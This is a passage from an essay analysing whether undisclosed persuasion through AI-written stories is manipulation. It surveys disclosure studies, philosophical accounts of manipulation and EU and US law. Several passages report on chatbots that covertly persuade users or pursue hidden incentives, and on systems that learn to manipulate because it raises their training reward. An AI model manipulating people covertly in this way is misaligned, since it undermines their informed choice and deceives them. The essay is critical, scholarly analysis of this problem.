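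Most surveys also ask about AI use. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), 24 of 34 participants wanted the government to regulate AI disclosure in news. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) asks academic readers which research tasks call for disclosure. Fang and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of people thought disclosure was necessary when AI writes product descriptions and taglines. That survey asked about AI use even though such texts are openly meant to sell.

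A few studies of chatbots ask people about the chatbot's purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people who had used a covertly persuasive chatbot were only 0.13 standard deviations more likely than a control group to say that the platform was "trying to persuade" them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked with a companion chatbot for a month and were then told its goal for each conversation. Some felt empowered by the explanation, while others were disenchanted. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people learned of a chatbot's hidden incentive and rated whether it was morally wrong. Those ratings don't show whether people want such incentives disclosed, since a reader could approve of a health service's aim and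 still want to be told about it.

### The missing question

A survey could ask readers of the walking story, "Should the newsletter have told you, before you read this, that a health service wanted it to get you walking?" It should ask separately whether the newsletter should have told them that an AI wrote the story. The answers would show which of the two facts readers care about more, and whether an AI label alone would satisfy those who want one.

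Participants should first read a story and say what they think it is for. The researchers would then tell each participant one randomly chosen fact: that an AI wrote the story, that a health service commissioned it to change readers' habits, or something trivial, such as that an editor cut 100 words. Participants would say whether they should have been told beforehand and how deceived they felt. The trivial fact serves as a control, because learning any fact afterwards can make people feel that it was hidden from them. With nearly 400 people per group, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 50% of one group and 60% of another wanted to be told.

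The survey should also vary who commissioned the story, since people may forgive a health service for an aim they would resent in a shoe company or a political party. Including a version by a human writer would show whether readers want to know about persuasive intent only when an AI is involved. The survey should also ask people who commission such stories the same questions. They would have to write the disclosure notice, and if they resemble the writers in Fang and colleagues' study, they will see less need for it than their readers.

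## When undisclosed persuasion through stories is manipulation, and what the law requires

A health service could defend not stating its aim by pointing out that the walking story contains no lies. Whether that defence is good enough depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about this.

Three cases show the disagreement. In the first, the newsletter prints the story about the widower without comment. In the second, a political party has an AI write "The night they turned us away", the memoir of a mother whose local emergency department had closed. The party posts it before a regional election under the name Karen, 43. Karen does not exist, and the post does not mention the party. In the third, an author has an AI write a novel, hoping to convince readers that inherited money ruins families. Shops sell it as fiction, with the author's name on the cover.

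### What makes influence manipulative

Robert Noggle surveys the main accounts of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this account requires something like a subliminal message, and none of the three stories works that way because readers can think about what they have read. A looser version counts every influence that doesn't work through reasons as manipulation. That would include much of what any story does, but also graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which few people would call manipulative.

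Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The woman with the newsletter doesn't realise that the story is meant to get her walking. She could easily find out if the health service's name is on the back page, but Karen's readers have no such clue.

Alan Strudler thinks an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. An experiment could partly test for this. If the walking story were just as effective with its aim printed at the top, it would not be manipulative in this sense. A weaker effect would be harder to interpret, because a notice can also make a story less enjoyable.

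Other philosophers treat manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind. In Noggle's 1996 version, a belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Karen's memoir is a clear case because readers come to believe in a witness who never existed. The walking story tricks nobody if walking helps people like the widower about as much as the plot suggests. The novel draws attention to one unhappy family, but readers know the family is invented.

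Supporters of this account disagree about whose standard decides whether a reason is bad. Claudia Mills holds that manipulators know the reasons they offer are bad. Others ask only whether the reasons are bad. A health service that sincerely overrated the benefits of walking would not be manipulative by the first standard but would be by the second.

A third group of accounts concerns concealed purpose. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. The party does this when it poses as a mother who wants people to hear her story. The health service is a harder case, since it has said nothing about its intentions, but printing the story between a crossword and a recipe suggests that the story is there for pleasure. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the method make the intention deniable. That would cover more cases, because the health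 service and the novelist could always reply that it was only a story.

Noggle objects that a teenager who nags for a phone manipulates without hiding anything. This shows that manipulation doesn't require a hidden aim, but it doesn't settle whether hiding an aim is one way to manipulate, which is the question that matters for the health service.

Carroll and colleagues describe four characteristics of manipulation by AI systems: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Because they were concerned with systems that manipulate without their designers intending it, they say a system has an incentive when influencing people increases its reward in training. The table instead applies incentive and intent to the people behind each story.

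| Mark | Walking story | Karen's memoir | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive: they gain if readers change | Yes, healthier patients | Yes, votes | Hardly, since sales matter more |
| Intent: they planned the change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness: readers are unaware of the attempt | Partly | Almost completely | Slightly |
| Harm: readers end up worse off | Unlikely | Possibly, if they vote on false evidence | Unlikely |

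Intent does not separate the cases, so the distinction depends mostly on covertness and harm, which are hard to define. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and agree to it are being persuaded, not manipulated. But they find it unclear what people must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert. The woman, for example, might know that an AI wrote the story but not why.

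Judging harm requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. The woman might have taken up walking anyway, or swimming. For Karen's readers, it means deciding whether they would have been better off voting differently, and the answer will depend on the politics of whoever gives it. Carroll and colleagues also mention a definition by Kenton and colleagues, who concede that it might wrongly class a story that plays on emotions as harmful.

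*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them, whether or not this harms them. If that definition covers people who steer readers with AI text, the walking story counts as manipulation however much good it does. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire in some cases.

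### Does the long history of persuasive stories excuse it?

Carroll and colleagues argue that covert influence undermines autonomy because people who don't notice it can neither consent to it nor decide to resist it. The woman could have thrown away a leaflet about walking, but she didn't know the story was meant to persuade her.

However, people have long used stories to persuade without saying so. Fables teach children to be honest, novelists attack social evils, and health campaigns put their messages into television dramas. Noggle finds it reasonable to think that playing on the emotions in drama is not wrong at all, because the usual presumption against manipulation does not apply there. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often valuable. She also argues that people subjected to them still make their own choices, so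 on her view the woman with the newsletter remains free to stay at home.

A critic can accept all this and still object that readers who agree to be moved by a story haven't agreed to be moved towards a goal set by someone they don't know is involved. Readers may expect a story to have a point without knowing whose point it is. Writers can't rely on that expectation either, since the older adults in the Umeå study often saw no clear purpose in persuasive stories. The historical examples also differ in how much they disclose. A fable often states its moral, and a novel names its author, but viewers of a drama may never learn that a health campaign influenced the script.

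Noels and colleagues point out that language models can also personalise messages for huge numbers of people without a matching rise in resources. When thousands of people read the same novel, reviewers can object to its moral in public. But if a system writes a different story for each subscriber, nobody else sees the one the woman receives. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis's similar concern that firms which personalise their marketing may produce too many versions to monitor or even recover later.

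The loss of public scrutiny matters even if each personalised story is only as effective as an ordinary short story. Personalised messages may be no more persuasive than good general ones, and Noels and colleagues report mixed results for political messages.

Few philosophers think that the health service's best defence, that it wants something good for its readers, settles the matter. Noggle imagines someone manipulating a friend into keeping her resolution not to return to an abusive partner. This seems justified overall, but an honest way would still have been better. The health service could be honest by printing one sentence above the story stating its aim. That may make the story less persuasive, since disclosing intent roughly halved one chatbot's effect, and some people who would have started walking might not. But by leaving the sentence out, the health service decides for its readers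 that the walks matter more than knowing its aim.

Consent is a stronger defence than good intentions. Carroll and colleagues accept that people can meaningfully consent to being influenced, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Lars did the same when he asked to be convinced to walk. A subscriber who signs up for "stories to keep me active" has also consented and needs no reminder above each story. But her consent doesn't cover an aim that someone adds later, such as selling her a particular brand of shoe.

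By this reasoning, Karen's memoir is manipulation, and the novel is an ordinary use of fiction. The walking story is a mild case that the health service could easily fix by asking subscribers beforehand or by stating its aim.

### What the law requires

The most relevant European Union rules are in the AI Act and the regulation on political advertising. The table compares them with American law on deceptive trade practices.

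| Rule | What it requires | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Chatbot users must know that they are talking to an AI | Origin |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | AI-generated text must carry a mark that machines can read | Origin |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Some published AI-written text must carry a label | Origin |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Nobody may use AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Technique and harm |
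| Regulation 2024/900 | Political advertisements must be recognisable as such and name their sponsor | Purpose, in general terms |
| American deceptive-practice law | Businesses must not mislead consumers | Truthfulness |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, so all of the article's duties now apply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

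The chatbot rule would cover a service that tells bedtime stories in conversation. The provider would have to make sure users knew they were talking to an AI, unless this was obvious, but would not have to disclose any aim behind the stories. The rule does not apply to a printed newsletter, because it covers only two-way exchanges.

The rule on published text comes closer. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, the official online text, anyone who uses AI professionally to write published text that is meant to inform people about "matters of public interest" must tell readers that AI generated it. They don't have to disclose this if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

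The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Text informs the public if it is intended to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Public health is a matter of public interest. The terms cover an article on a lifestyle website that compares diets for a particular disease, but not an AI-generated fantasy novel.

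The walking story falls between the diet article and the fantasy novel. It is fiction, but a health service publishes it to convey that walking is good for older people. Even if the rule applies, the health service can avoid the label by having a qualified person review the story. The reviewer must examine the substance and check the facts, not just correct the spelling. But a reviewer could confirm every claim about walking and approve the story without anyone telling readers why the health service commissioned it.

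Karen's memoir is more clearly covered, because the party presents it as fact and it concerns public services and an election. The party could hardly rely on the exception, since any serious fact-check would reveal that Karen does not exist. If the party added an AI-generated photograph of her, it would probably also have to label the photograph as a deepfake, a category that covers images, audio and video but not text. The text rule does not cover the novel.

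Two limits of Article 50(4) matter for persuasive stories. First, text counts as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. The guidelines exclude a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. A story written for a single subscriber would probably be exempt for the same reason, although such stories get the least public scrutiny. Second, if an organisation commissions an advertising agency and has no say in how the agency uses AI, the agency has to disclose the AI use and the organisation does not, even though the story serves the organisation's aim.

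The European Commission lists "manipulation at scale" among the risks that Article 50 should reduce, yet none of the required notices has to state a purpose. A story app that read a reader's emotions from her facial expressions and adapted its plot to them would have to tell her that it did so, but the Commission specifies that this notice need not give the purpose.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

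Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act addresses manipulation and has applied since February 2025. As quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Under the provisional wording in Algolia's *Article 5*, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

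The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban applies only when all its conditions are met. The last is that the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The walking story doesn't meet this condition unless it pushes people into exercise that is dangerous for them. Karen's memoir uses a deceptive technique, but a regulator would have to show that voting on false evidence did someone significant harm. The ban would more likely cover a story about a cancer patient who recovers after giving up chemotherapy, if its publisher designed it to make readers give up chemotherapy too.

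*Strengthening the EU AI Act* interprets the word "purposefully" as a requirement of intent, which would exclude manipulation that happens by chance but include a systematic pattern in a system's behaviour. On that reading, a model could in principle fall under the ban for a tendency that nobody chose. The Commission also recognises "lawful persuasion", which, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The ban is much narrower than the labelling rules, so breaking one of those rules does not by itself amount to prohibited manipulation.

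### Rules on political advertising and trade

Regulation 2024/900 comes closest to requiring a statement of purpose. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise it, political advertisements must be identified as such and name their sponsors. If a sponsor uses personal data to target people, those people must also be told the main reasons they received the advertisement. These duties apply whether a person or a model wrote the text.

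The party would therefore have to mark Karen's memoir as a political advertisement and put its own name on it. Readers would then know roughly what the story was for, but not that Karen was invented. The walking story is not political advertising, and a novel about inheritance normally would not be either, so the regulation would not help their readers.

In the United States, federal and state laws prohibit deceptive trade practices. If a shoe company published an invented customer's account of how its shoes got him walking again, most of these laws wouldn't require proof that the company intended to deceive, according to Carroll and colleagues, who draw on Willis. Courts still treat such proof as key evidence, though, and there is little precedent on what intent means when an algorithm produced the text.

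Personalisation makes these cases harder to prove. Courts usually ask whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable person, but that test fits poorly when a company writes a story for one reader at a particular moment. The law also seems better suited to dealing with false claims than with hidden persuasive intent. An openly fictional story about a widower in comfortable shoes might contain no false statement about the shoes. The health service and the party would mostly fall outside laws that govern trade.

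### Could a law require a statement of purpose?

None of these laws would require the newsletter to print "We want this story to get you walking." Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators could add a disclosure of intent to the AI label, using the political advertising regulation as a model. Such a rule would suit a chatbot with written instructions better than fiction.

Lawmakers would first have to decide which aims require a notice. The health service wants its readers to walk, to enjoy the newsletter and perhaps to think well of the service. If the law applied only when persuasion was the main purpose, a publisher could claim that entertainment came first. Covering any persuasive purpose would require a notice on nearly every serious novel. A narrower rule could cover organisations that commission a story to change a specific belief or action, and exempt books sold as fiction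 under an author's name. The walking story would need a notice under this rule, but a company could avoid one by publishing its message as a novel.

Proving an aim would also be difficult. If the health service prompted an AI for a story to make retired people walk, the prompt would be good evidence. But the health service could instead ask for "a warm story about a widower who discovers his local park" and get much the same text. It could also generate 50 stories, test them, and print the one that gets the most people walking. No prompt would then mention persuasion, but the choice of story would reveal the aim. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that a system's incentives depend on its whole training setup, not only its stated objective. Inspectors would therefore need the test results and the reasons for choosing a story, as well as the prompts.

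Publishers could also lie about a story's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a disclosure of purpose relies on what the deployer reports and can therefore mislead, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A shoe company might write that it hopes its story will "brighten your morning", which could be true but omit that the story is also meant to sell shoes. Such a notice could be worse than none, because it would give readers who might have been suspicious a reason to relax. If honest publishers used notices and dishonest ones did not, readers might also start to assume that a story without a notice had no persuasive aim.

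Requiring stories to name their sponsor would avoid some of these problems. Payments and contracts leave records, so an inspector can check who commissioned a story more easily than why. Often the name would be enough, since most readers could guess why a health service would pay for a story about walking. But if a party published Karen's memoir through a group called Neighbours for Better Care, the group's name would tell readers less, unless the law also required the story to name the group's funder.
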